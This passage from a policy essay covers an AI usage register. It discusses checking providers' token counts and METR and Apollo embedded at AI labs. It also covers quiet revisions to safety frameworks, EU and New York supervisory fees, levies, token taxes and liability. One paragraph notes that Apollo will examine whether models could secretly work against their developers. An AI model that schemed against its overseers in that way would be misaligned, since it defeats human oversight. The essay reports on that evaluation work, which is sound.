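The provider would also have to explain how its chips were used. If its scheduling records show 53,000 chips serving customers all year, 1.5 quadrillion tokens would mean the chips ran at an average of only 18% of full speed. Lower demand at night could explain this, and hourly records would show whether it did.

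A reconciliation like this can expose a 40% gap but not a small one. If the office knows only that the average price was between $1.60 and $2.40, any return between about 2.1 and 3.1 quadrillion tokens is consistent with the sales. A provider that processed 2.5 quadrillion could leave out nearly 400 trillion and pass the check. It could also leave out its free chatbot, because free use brings in no sales. The office should use the result to decide which providers to examine, not to replace the reported figure with its own estimate.

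### Assessors inside the labs

The outside assessors who recently started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest thing today to on-site examiners. None of their published assignments includes checking how much customers use the models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a team from the nonprofit METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Someone checking a volume return would need customer accounts to test the invoices and the number of active parameters, which Anthropic might well treat as architecture.

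Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers can't see the evaluation team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. The office running the register could adopt the same barrier, since its examiners would move between competing providers.

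An earlier METR project at Anthropic came closer to examining usage. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The usage data were presumably about Anthropic's own staff, because the project asked how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying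 they protect commercially sensitive information and avoid showing rivals how to go faster.

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2. It called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone reading only the public version could reasonably have assumed 1.3. An examiner with access to internal figures can catch a defensible but uninformative statement like this, which an auditor looking only for false numbers would probably pass.

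OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

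The publication terms also give OpenAI more control. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its conclusions.

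Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

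For a register, the biggest weakness of both programs is that the companies joined voluntarily and picked the assessors. A law could instead let the office choose its examiners and give them the right to see billing and scheduling records. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would start with government examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the biggest banks. Accredited private firms could take over some of the work later. In the final phase, the developer would choose one firm for each area of risk and the government would assign another. The plan covers safety rather than usage, but the assigned firm would be just as useful for checking token counts, because it wouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract.

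In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that METR's team of six can't audit a frontier lab. A small team is a serious problem when the job is to find unknown dangers in a mass of documents, but checking a token count is a much narrower task. Two examiners could pick a random day, add up the raw usage logs themselves, and compare the total with the provider's figure for that day. Checking how the provider sorted requests by field would take more people, since someone has to judge the cases.

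### When the definitions change

A provider can also lower its reported volume by changing what it counts, without entering a false number. It might start treating automatic retries as failed requests, reword the classifier's instructions, or move a product from customer use to internal use.

The best evidence on how AI companies describe such revisions comes from their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing models for dangerous abilities. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version its author could retrieve from twelve developers and compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. In eight pairs, the developer had published some account of its changes. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to something like a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. The developers' accounts didn't mention 30% of these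 changes. For another 34%, they named the commitment or its general type but not what had changed or in which direction.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of revisions to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced an example that helped define one threshold, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with a vaguer reference to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Developers also changed the text of nine files while keeping the same address or version label, and two of those changes were material.

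Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand. When two other models rechecked a sample, they agreed with the final codes 94% of the time on whether the developer had mentioned a change, but only 76% when they also had to judge how fully the developer had described it. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide changes, since the people who write these accounts may care more about what they have added.

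Safety frameworks are promises in prose, so these percentages don't predict how often a company would quietly redefine a token. But a company that pays by volume would have a stronger reason to do it. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code calls for a changelog, but neither requires a list of every change. Zhu proposes such a list, with the direction of each change, or a marked-up copy of the old text. A register could go further, because its filings contain numbers. A provider that changes a definition could report one quarter's usage under both the old and new versions. If usage were 1 trillion tokens under the old definition and 900 billion under the new, the change in definition alone would have lowered reported volume by 10%.

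### What to publish

Companies have good reasons to keep detailed returns secret. If the provider in the reconciliation published both its $5 billion in sales and its 2.5 quadrillion tokens, a rival could work out that it charged an average of $2 per million tokens. If it published the number of chips serving customers too, a rival could estimate how efficiently the provider ran them. Anthropic describes information about its computing as commercially sensitive. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is weaker here, because a token count doesn't reveal how to build a better model.

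The register would also be worth stealing, because it would show how every large provider was doing in each field, possibly weeks before listed companies reported their results. For the same reason, the office would have to bar its staff from trading in those companies' shares. The office could limit the damage from a theft by collecting totals without prompts or customer names. Examiners could inspect invoices and logs on the provider's premises and take away only their findings.

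The main argument for publishing the returns is that more people would check them. Provider A's rivals, who would each pay part of the $17 million it avoided, know the market well and might notice that its share looked too low. Researchers could compare the returns with Epoch's estimates and OpenRouter's data. Alphabet already announces its monthly tokens, so it would struggle to argue that its total is a secret, though it could more plausibly argue this about its breakdown by field.

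The usual compromise is to keep returns confidential and publish totals. Under ARI's plan, developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far AI has automated their own research, and the government would publish a combined report once a year. The same arrangement would work for most usage figures, but totals can reveal individual returns when there are few companies. If only two providers serve law firms and the office publishes a total of 10 trillion tokens, the one that processed 7 trillion can work out that the other processed 3 trillion. With three providers, any two could pool their figures to find the third's.

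Statistical agencies avoid revealing individual companies' figures by withholding totals that cover too few companies or that one company dominates. The office could publish a field's total only if at least five providers contributed and none accounted for more than, say, 60% of it, and otherwise merge the field with a similar one. It could publish each company's own figures after two years, when most of the models they cover would be obsolete. It could publish the definitions and every change to them immediately, since a rival could learn very little about sales from them.

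## Setting a fee from the reported data

A government could base three kinds of charge on a provider register. A cost-recovery fee pays for the office that runs the register. A levy raises money for some other purpose, such as supporting the arts. A corrective charge makes providers pay for the harm their models do to other people, which gives them a reason to reduce it.

| Charge | What determines the amount | Data needed | Legal basis |
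|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-recovery fee | The office's budget | A list of payers and one rough measure of size | A law that lets the office charge for its costs |
| Levy for a purpose | The rate the legislature picks | Whatever the legislature decides to tax, such as revenue or tokens | Usually a tax law |
| Corrective charge | The harm done to others | Volume, error rate and harm per error in each field | Usually a tax law, with evidence to support the rate |

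An office authorized only to recover its costs can't raise money for anything else. If a register cost $20 million a year to run and the office collected $50 million, the companies could argue that the extra $30 million was a tax the legislature had never approved. EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 member states, so getting a tax approved there may be harder than getting good usage data.

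### The EU's fee for large platforms

The EU already charges a fee based on usage. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act requires the Commission to charge the largest online platforms and search engines an annual fee to cover the estimated cost of supervising them. Each service's fee must be proportionate to its average number of monthly active recipients in the EU.

The formula is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2023):

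basic amount = estimated costs × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

Each service's share of the bill is proportional to U × T, where U is a coefficient that rises with the number of users and T is the fraction of the year for which the service counted as "very large". Suppose three services split a bill of €50 million, two with 100 million users and one with 300 million, and U is the number of users in millions. If the biggest service counted as very large for only half the year and the other two for all of it, its U × T is 150 and the total is 350. It pays €21.4 million and the other two pay €14.3 million each.

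The regulation also caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the preceding financial year, or of its group's profit if the group publishes consolidated accounts. A group with a profit of €20 billion can't pay more than €10 million, but if its share based on user numbers comes to €3 million, it pays €3 million. Insurance Journal and some other press reports wrongly describe 0.05% as the fee itself. When a provider's share exceeds its cap, the Commission divides the excess among the other providers by the same formula, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole bill.

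The timetable is the same each year. The Commission publishes its cost estimate by June 30, and providers send their accounts by August 31. The Commission sends each provider a provisional figure by September 30 and gives it two weeks to comment. It issues the final decision by November 30, and payment is due by December 31. If a provider doesn't send the documents needed to work out its ceiling, the Commission assumes the provider hasn't reached it. The office running an AI register could copy this rule so that it doesn't have to chase companies for documents that would lower their fees.

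According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission charged €58.2 million in fees in 2024 to pay for supervision in 2025. It spent only €42.6 million of this, partly because it hired staff later than planned. In 2025 it charged €54.8 million for 2026, and every provider paid on time.

The money for 2025 paid for the equivalent of 138 full-time staff, as well as computer systems and outside expertise. The ordinary EU budget paid for another €3.6 million of work under the act, such as general policy guidance, because Article 43 doesn't cover it.

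The Commission will subtract the unspent €15.7 million from its estimate for 2027. That benefits the companies that pay for 2027, which aren't necessarily the ones that overpaid for 2025. The mismatch is small among social networks, whose user numbers change slowly. It could be larger among AI providers, because their market shares can change within months. An AI register should therefore credit each company with its own share of the surplus.

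### A loss-making provider with 159 million users

The ceiling reduces a loss-making provider's fee to zero, however many people use its service. This will soon matter for ChatGPT, for which OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly recipients in the EU when the Commission designated it in August.

OpenAI will owe little or nothing for 2026 because the fee starts only when the strictest duties apply, four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) says those duties begin for OpenAI at the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) says January. OpenAI's first full fee will therefore come in late 2027, based on the user figures available on August 31, 2027, and the company's profit or loss for 2026.

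Slaughter and May count 28 services on the list. As a rough illustration, suppose they average 150 million users each, for a total of 4.2 billion. ChatGPT's 159.1 million would be 3.8% of that, or about €2.1 million of a €54.8 million bill. What OpenAI actually paid would depend on its profit:

| Profit in the preceding year | Ceiling | OpenAI pays | Others cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €5 million | €2.1 million | Nothing |
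| €1 billion | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1.6 million |
| A loss | Zero | Nothing | €2.1 million |

OpenAI would need a profit of about €4.2 billion before it paid its full share.

Insurance Journal reports Meta's complaint that companies with losses pay nothing "even if they have a large user base", leaving other companies with a disproportionate bill. The Commission answers, in the notes to its 2023 regulation, that the ceiling is meant to measure a company's ability to pay. The exemption for loss-making companies is deliberate and applies even if the losses come from another part of the business.

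This flaw is small for 28 mostly established platforms, since the other 27 services in the example would each pay about €77,000 more. A register of AI companies could have a much bigger problem because a lab can grow very large while losing money. If loss-making labs handled 60% of all tokens, the remaining providers would pay two and a half times their normal shares. A ceiling based on revenue would avoid this. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with sales of $10 billion would pay up to $1 million whether or not it made a profit.

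### Why the court annulled the fees

TikTok and Meta both challenged their fees for 2023, and the EU's General Court annulled them on September 10, 2025. The dispute was partly about the source of the Commission's user numbers. Platforms had counted their users in different ways, and some claimed that their figures were confidential. The Commission therefore estimated every platform's users from data supplied by Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two companies that track app and website use. It attached a description of this method to each company's fee decision.

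In the TikTok case, the General Court of the European Union accepted most of this (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2025). TikTok had argued that the Commission should have used the numbers the platforms reported, or asked for more information where those numbers seemed wrong. The court replied that the law allows the Commission to use other available data. It added that each platform's fee depends on how its user count compares with the others', so the Commission had good reason to measure them all in the same way.

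The Commission lost because it had set out its method for counting users in a decision addressed to one company instead of in a delegated act, which is a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. Article 43 requires the detailed method for setting the fees to be in a delegated act, and the court held that this includes the counting method because the user count is "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object to it. A decision addressed to one company doesn't go through this process.

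The Commission argued that it would have to update a detailed method every year and that publishing one might expose confidential data. The court rejected both arguments. The method attached to the decisions contained no confidential data, and the Commission hadn't shown that a delegated act would protect such data less well.

Meta and TikTok haven't got their money back. The court found no error in the duty to pay, and immediate refunds might have left the Commission unable to supervise anyone. The court therefore kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the problem, which it must do within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. A Commission spokesperson described this as "a purely formal correction". Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the Commission's appeal in the Meta case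 to November 20, 2025. The TikTok judgment is also under appeal, so the 12 months haven't started.

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a new act in 2026. The Legal 500 reported on November 10 that the Commission still hadn't adopted one on counting users for designation, and there is no sign of one for the fee. De la Vega (2025) notes in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee* that the Commission could add the method to the existing regulation, so it may not need a completely new act.

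At the end of March, companies had eleven cases pending over the fees, six of them about the 2025 fees. Amazon and Zalando had joined Meta, TikTok, Google and the company behind Stripchat in bringing cases. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, described the fee disputes as still unresolved in August. TikTok had also challenged the profit ceiling and the way the Commission passes unpaid amounts to other companies. The General Court didn't need to decide those points, so a court could still strike down the ceiling in a later case.

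The same court ruled in the Technius case that the Commission could designate a platform without prescribing a counting method. The two rulings are compatible because Article 43 requires a detailed method for the fee, while the act allows but does not require the Commission to adopt one for designation. Legislators elsewhere can avoid the same dispute by putting the counting rules in the regulation that creates the fee. Those rules should also cover what the office may do when a company's figures are missing or unusable, including whether it may buy estimates from outside firms.

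### New York's "pro rata shares"

New York requires large frontier developers to pay the costs of administering the Act, including its register, in "pro rata shares" (section 1428, subdivision 4, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The section doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The costs include indirect ones, so developers could be paying for part of the Department of Financial Services' rent and computer systems as well as the salaries of the staff who read their filings.

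The office that runs the register can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley, so it could choose the basis for the fee itself. It doesn't appear to have done so, although companies must register by January 1, 2027. The listed contents of the disclosure statement don't include revenue, users or tokens, so from those contents alone the office could do little except divide the bill equally.

Group revenue is the most obvious alternative, since a company already has to know its revenue to tell whether the law covers it. A court would probably accept either basis. A fee based on tokens or users would be harder to defend without a clear rule, because the Act doesn't mention them as measures of a company's size.

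The office's costs are probably small so far. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September the governor announced the office's first full-time hire, with more to follow. But there may be only a handful of companies to share the costs. If the office spent $6 million and divided it equally among three registered companies, each would owe $2 million. If a fourth registered, each would owe $1.5 million. Registered companies therefore have a reason to tell the office about any company that should have registered but hasn't.

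### Dividing $20 million among four firms

An invented example shows how much the choice of fee basis matters. Firm A runs a popular chatbot. Firm B sells mainly to other businesses. Firm C is a large technology company with its own chatbot, a search engine and a large cloud business. Firm D is a retailer that trained a frontier model only for its own use. The office needs $20 million.

| Firm | Revenue a year | Users | Customer tokens a month |
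|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | 900 million | 300 trillion |
| B | $30 billion | 100 million | 500 trillion |
| C | $300 billion | 1 billion | 1,200 trillion |
| D | $140 billion | None | None |

Each firm would pay the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Firm | Equal shares | By revenue | By users | By tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
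| C | 5.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three firms with customers for their models, firm A's fee changes by the largest proportion depending on the measure used. It pays seven and a half times as much when the fee is based on users as when it is based on revenue, because most of its users pay little or nothing. A fee based on users favors firm B, since each of its business customers may serve thousands of people who aren't in its user count. Firm C happens to pay $12 million whether the fee is based on revenue or tokens. Its revenue includes advertising and cloud storage, so a good year for advertising would raise a revenue-based fee even if nobody used its models more.

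Firm D pays nothing if the fee is based on users or tokens, even though supervising it might cost nearly as much as supervising firm A. A zero fee would be reasonable if New York's office only checked usage returns, but the office also reads the safety frameworks and quarterly risk summaries that firm D has to file.

A mixed fee would match those costs better. If the office split half the bill equally and half in proportion to tokens, firm A would pay $4 million, B $5 million, C $8.5 million and D $2.5 million. The equal part would cover work that every registrant creates, and the token part would cover work that grows with use, such as checking samples of billing records.

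The mixed fee also halves what a firm can save by underreporting its tokens. If the office based the fee on tokens alone and firm B reported 250 trillion instead of 500 trillion, its bill would fall from $5 million to about $2.9 million, and firms A and C would pay the other $2.1 million between them. Under the mixed fee, firm B would save about $1.1 million.

None of these amounts would matter much to the firms. Even the largest bill relative to revenue, firm A's $9 million, is 0.03% of its sales. Dividing the cost equally or by revenue would be good enough for New York to start with, and neither method requires a system for counting tokens. A cost-recovery fee alone doesn't justify collecting detailed usage data.

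### Mistral's proposed levy

A levy for a wider purpose could cost companies far more. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy of 1% to 1.5% of European revenue on every company that sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a central European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector.

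In return, AI developers would get protection from lawsuits over training on material anyone can find online. Mensch argues that the current system, which lets authors and publishers opt out of AI training, doesn't work for either side because copyrighted works keep spreading online and European developers face inconsistent rules. The levy wouldn't replace licensing deals, which Mensch expects to grow for uses other than training.

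At these rates, a provider with European sales of €3.7 billion to €5.5 billion would pay about as much as all the large platforms together pay in supervisory fees. The levy wouldn't need a volume register, because companies already split their sales by country for their accounts. They might have to separate AI sales from other sales, though. If a cloud company sells storage and model access in one €100 package, it could attribute €20 or €60 of the price to AI.

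The proposal only weakly links what a company pays to whose work it used. A company that earns €1 billion from a coding assistant would pay €10 million to €15 million towards culture, while a company that earns €50 million from imitating illustrators would pay at most €750,000. ITPro points out that individual creators wouldn't receive payment for their own works either. The European Parliament has instead recommended fair payment for the use of copyrighted material, with voluntary collective licenses in each sector and a right for owners to refuse. It rejects a global license to train on everything for a flat-rate payment.

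Mistral also has an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. A levy on revenue would cost its much larger American rivals more in total, and protection from lawsuits could be worth more to a young company with less money for legal fees. That protection is a large part of what companies would get for paying the levy, and its value depends little on how much people use their models.

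### Token taxes

The term "token tax" can mean a percentage of revenue or, more literally, a fixed charge per million tokens. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government, which would redistribute it. Amodei called this a token tax, but it would work like Mistral's levy, since the amount would depend on the price of the tokens and not on their number.

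The difference is large because prices vary so much. Take the earlier example of two providers that each sell a trillion tokens at very different prices:

| | At $5 per million | At 50 cents per million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Revenue tax of 3% | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Token tax of 10 cents per million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Token tax as a share of revenue | 2% | 20% |

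The token tax would therefore fall hardest on cheap models. It would also apply to free use, which a revenue tax misses. Google's products process about 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, so taxing all of them at 10 cents per million would raise around $3.8 billion a year. Some of that would come from AI answers in search, which nobody pays for directly.

The revenue would be hard to predict. Google's volume grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026, so at a constant rate the revenue from it would have grown by the same factor. If prices fell while volume grew, the tax would also take a rising share of companies' income.

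A tax on tokens would also give companies a reason to change how they count them. A provider that switched to a tokenizer that splits the same text into 250,000 tokens instead of 320,000 would cut its tax by 22% without changing what its customers received. The tax would therefore need the same conversion from tokens to characters that a return needs.

The main argument for taxing AI is that governments depend heavily on wage taxes, and revenue from these would shrink if AI replaced many workers. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, assesses taxes on tokens, computing and robots in light of this danger. The paper suggests that taxes on human consumption could become the main source of revenue in the first stage of such a change. Later, if AI systems used much of the economy's output themselves, these taxes might no longer raise enough.

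This is a better argument for an ordinary sales or value-added tax than for a token tax introduced now. A token tax would fall on businesses' inputs as well as on what people consume. If a law firm used taxed tokens to prepare a contract for a bakery, the tax would add to the firm's fees and then to the price of bread. A bakery whose lawyers did the same work by hand would avoid the tax, even if that took longer and cost more. Value-added tax prevents this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on their purchases, and a token tax could do the same for business customers. But it would then raise much less, because much AI use is at work.

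Customers might also use less. If they responded to price as strongly as Demirer and colleagues estimated, a provider that passed on the whole 20% tax in the example might lose nearly a fifth of its volume. That loss is probably too high for a tax that every provider pays, because customers would have fewer cheaper sellers to switch to than if only one provider raised its price.

An American state that wanted a token tax would also have to comply with the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. If a state taxed AI legal advice but not the same advice from a human lawyer, a provider could argue that the tax was discriminatory.

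### A charge for wrong answers

A corrective charge is the only one of these payments that would really need volume by field. For each field, the office would multiply the number of requests by the error rate and by the average harm that a wrong answer does, and then add up the results:

charge = sum over all fields of (volume × error rate × harm per error)

The figures for one provider might look like this. All of them are invented, and nobody has good estimates for the harm column.

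| Field | Requests a year | Error rate | Harm per error | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 billion | 3% | $0.50 | $15 million |
| Law | 200 million | 5% | $2 | $20 million |
| Cooking | 3 billion | 4% | $0.001 | $120,000 |

Cooking makes up 71% of the requests but only 0.3% of the charge. A charge on total volume would instead fall mostly on harmless questions.

The formula also lowers the fee for providers with more accurate models. If the provider cut its error rate in health from 3% to 2%, it would save $5 million a year. This works only if the office measures each provider's own error rate. If it used an industry average, a provider could reduce its bill mainly by answering fewer health questions, however accurate its model was. But error rates are hard to measure reliably, and a dispute over one percentage point in health alone would put $5 million a year at stake.

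### What the formula leaves out

Harm per error is the least reliable number in the formula, because most wrong answers do no damage and a few do a great deal. Suppose that, of the provider's 30 million wrong answers about health in the example, 15 each lead to an injury that costs $1 million and the rest do no harm. The average harm is then 50 cents per wrong answer, and the charge is $15 million. If there are 30 such injuries, the charge doubles to $30 million. The office would have to find those 15 or 30 cases among 30 million wrong answers and establish that the model's advice caused the injuries. Many of the injured people would never tell anyone they had asked a chatbot.

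Doctors could rate how dangerous a sample of answers would be if people followed the advice. To set a charge, the office would also need to know how often people follow it and what their injuries cost. Its estimate of the average harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the average harm were $5, the health charge would be $150 million, so a small error in the token count would hardly matter by comparison.

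It is also unclear whose losses should count. A company that knows a model's error rate can weigh the risk when deciding whether to buy, so a charge for the company's own losses might discourage use that is worth the risk. A patient whose clinic relies on the model hasn't made that choice. People who use a chatbot at home are in between, because they choose to use it but may have little idea how often it is wrong.

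The formula also ignores benefits. Suppose that without the model, people would get 5% of the same health questions wrong. The model's 3% error rate then prevents 20 million mistakes a year, but its provider still owes $15 million. If the charge led people to take 100 million of those questions elsewhere, they would make 2 million more mistakes. The office could instead charge only for errors above what people would make without the model, but in this example that would mean paying the provider a subsidy.

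The office also cannot assume that models always help, since people in Bean and colleagues' study did worse with a model than with their usual sources. It would need a similar comparison in every field, using current models, to know whether it should charge providers or pay them.

Liability creates the opposite problem, because a provider could pay twice for the same harm. If its model causes $10 million of harm and a court orders it to compensate the victims in full, the provider already has the right incentive to prevent it. Adding a corrective charge would bring the provider's cost to $20 million. The simplest solution is to let providers deduct the damages they have paid from the charge. If $3 million of the $15 million of harm in health led to compensation, the charge would fall to $12 million.

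Deductions would take some work to administer, because lawsuits can last for years. The office might charge a provider in 2027 for an injury that a court didn't order the provider to compensate until 2031, and would then have to refund part of that charge. The charge would also go to the government, not to the people who were hurt, unless the legislature directed it to a compensation fund.

The charge might also drive customers to models that the office can't see. In the health example, the charge is 1.5 cents per request. The recipe app's 550 tokens would cost about 0.3 cents at $5 per million, so the charge on a health question of the same length would be more than five times its price. A company that sells software to clinics could avoid the charge by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers.

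Patients could be worse off as a result. If the company moved 100 million requests from a model with a 3% error rate to a downloaded one with a 6% error rate, wrong answers would double from 3 million to 6 million. The register would show 3 million fewer wrong answers, and the government would lose $1.5 million in charges. Charging large businesses that run downloaded models would reduce the problem, but small businesses and people who run models on their own laptops would still avoid the charge.

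A legislature could first try a corrective charge in one narrow field, such as drug doses, where pharmacists can check the answers and hospitals already record many of the injuries. For a few years, the office could calculate each provider's charge without collecting it, and compare the charges with the injuries that hospitals trace to a model's advice.

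## Using the register in liability cases

A corrective charge goes to the government, while a successful lawsuit pays the person who was hurt. That person can use a register to find out who supplied the model, and the register's accuracy figures may help show what was wrong with the model. The register rarely helps prove that the model caused the injury. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI harms as hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because model developers, app builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

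### The law in December 2026

The biggest change is in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their products. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU recently corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Models released by then stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new products.

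Member states have until December 9 to pass their own versions of the directive. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany published its act in October, but Ireland still had no public draft on December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, injured people may have to rely on the old law for a while.

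The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might have a claim under it, but someone who overpays their taxes on such advice would not.

A provider could also argue that a wrong answer is only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper that had printed a harmful health tip. The argument is probably weaker for a chatbot, because the directive expressly covers AI systems, and its preamble makes manufacturers liable for unexpected behavior in products designed to be capable of it.

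The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing over negligence rather than a defect, mainly by letting courts order disclosure and presume a causal link. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025, which leaves those claims to national law. In the UK, Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products and is taking comments until January 14.

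New York's RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue over a violation. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the Act preserves remedies under other laws and lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. An injured New Yorker therefore can't sue a company for failing to register, but could look up a registered company and sue it for negligence.

### Finding the defendant and its owners

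Suppose the supermarket's recipe app gives unsafe instructions for cooking kidney beans and someone falls ill. Under the EU directive, the supermarket is the manufacturer of the app and the model's provider is the manufacturer of a component. If the model was defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, so they may never need to know the provider's name. If the supermarket pays, it can try to recover the money from the provider.

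The register matters more when the company behind the app is insolvent or can't be found, or when the claimant wants to hold the provider itself responsible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google didn't run the chatbot but remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. To sue companies further up the supply chain, a claimant needs each company's legal name and address.

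Ownership records help a claimant if the registered company has few assets. Courts don't normally make shareholders pay a company's debts, but a parent company may be liable for its own conduct if it trained the model or decided to release it without safeguards. New York's disclosure statement names everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, so a claimant's lawyer can use it to look for such a parent.

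For a provider outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer and the provider's authorized representative in the EU liable. A European register should therefore list the representative. Listing it may not be enough to get victims compensated, since a representative could be a small office with no money to pay damages. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German parliament has asked the government to consider requiring representatives to carry liability insurance.

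The weak point is still the link between an app and its model. Under the directive, if an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a shop or other distributor becomes liable itself unless it names such a company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. A register law could give app makers the same deadline for naming the model they used.

### Reported accuracy as evidence

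Suppose a provider states in its return to the register that its model answers 94% of questions about drug doses correctly, and a wrong dose then injures someone. The claimant's lawyer will argue that the provider knew that about 6% of its answers were wrong and sold the model to clinics anyway. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the provider should have foreseen the danger and didn't take reasonable care. The return would be good evidence that the provider foresaw it.

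Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The company chooses the odds but not the individual rolls, and its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known about the bad outcomes. An error rate for each field roughly describes those odds.

Scores can also help define reasonable care. If three rivals scored 98% on the same test at a similar price, a claimant could argue that a safer design was available. This argument is weaker under the EU directive, where a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. But manufacturers there can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A provider could hardly argue this about an error rate it had reported in its own return.

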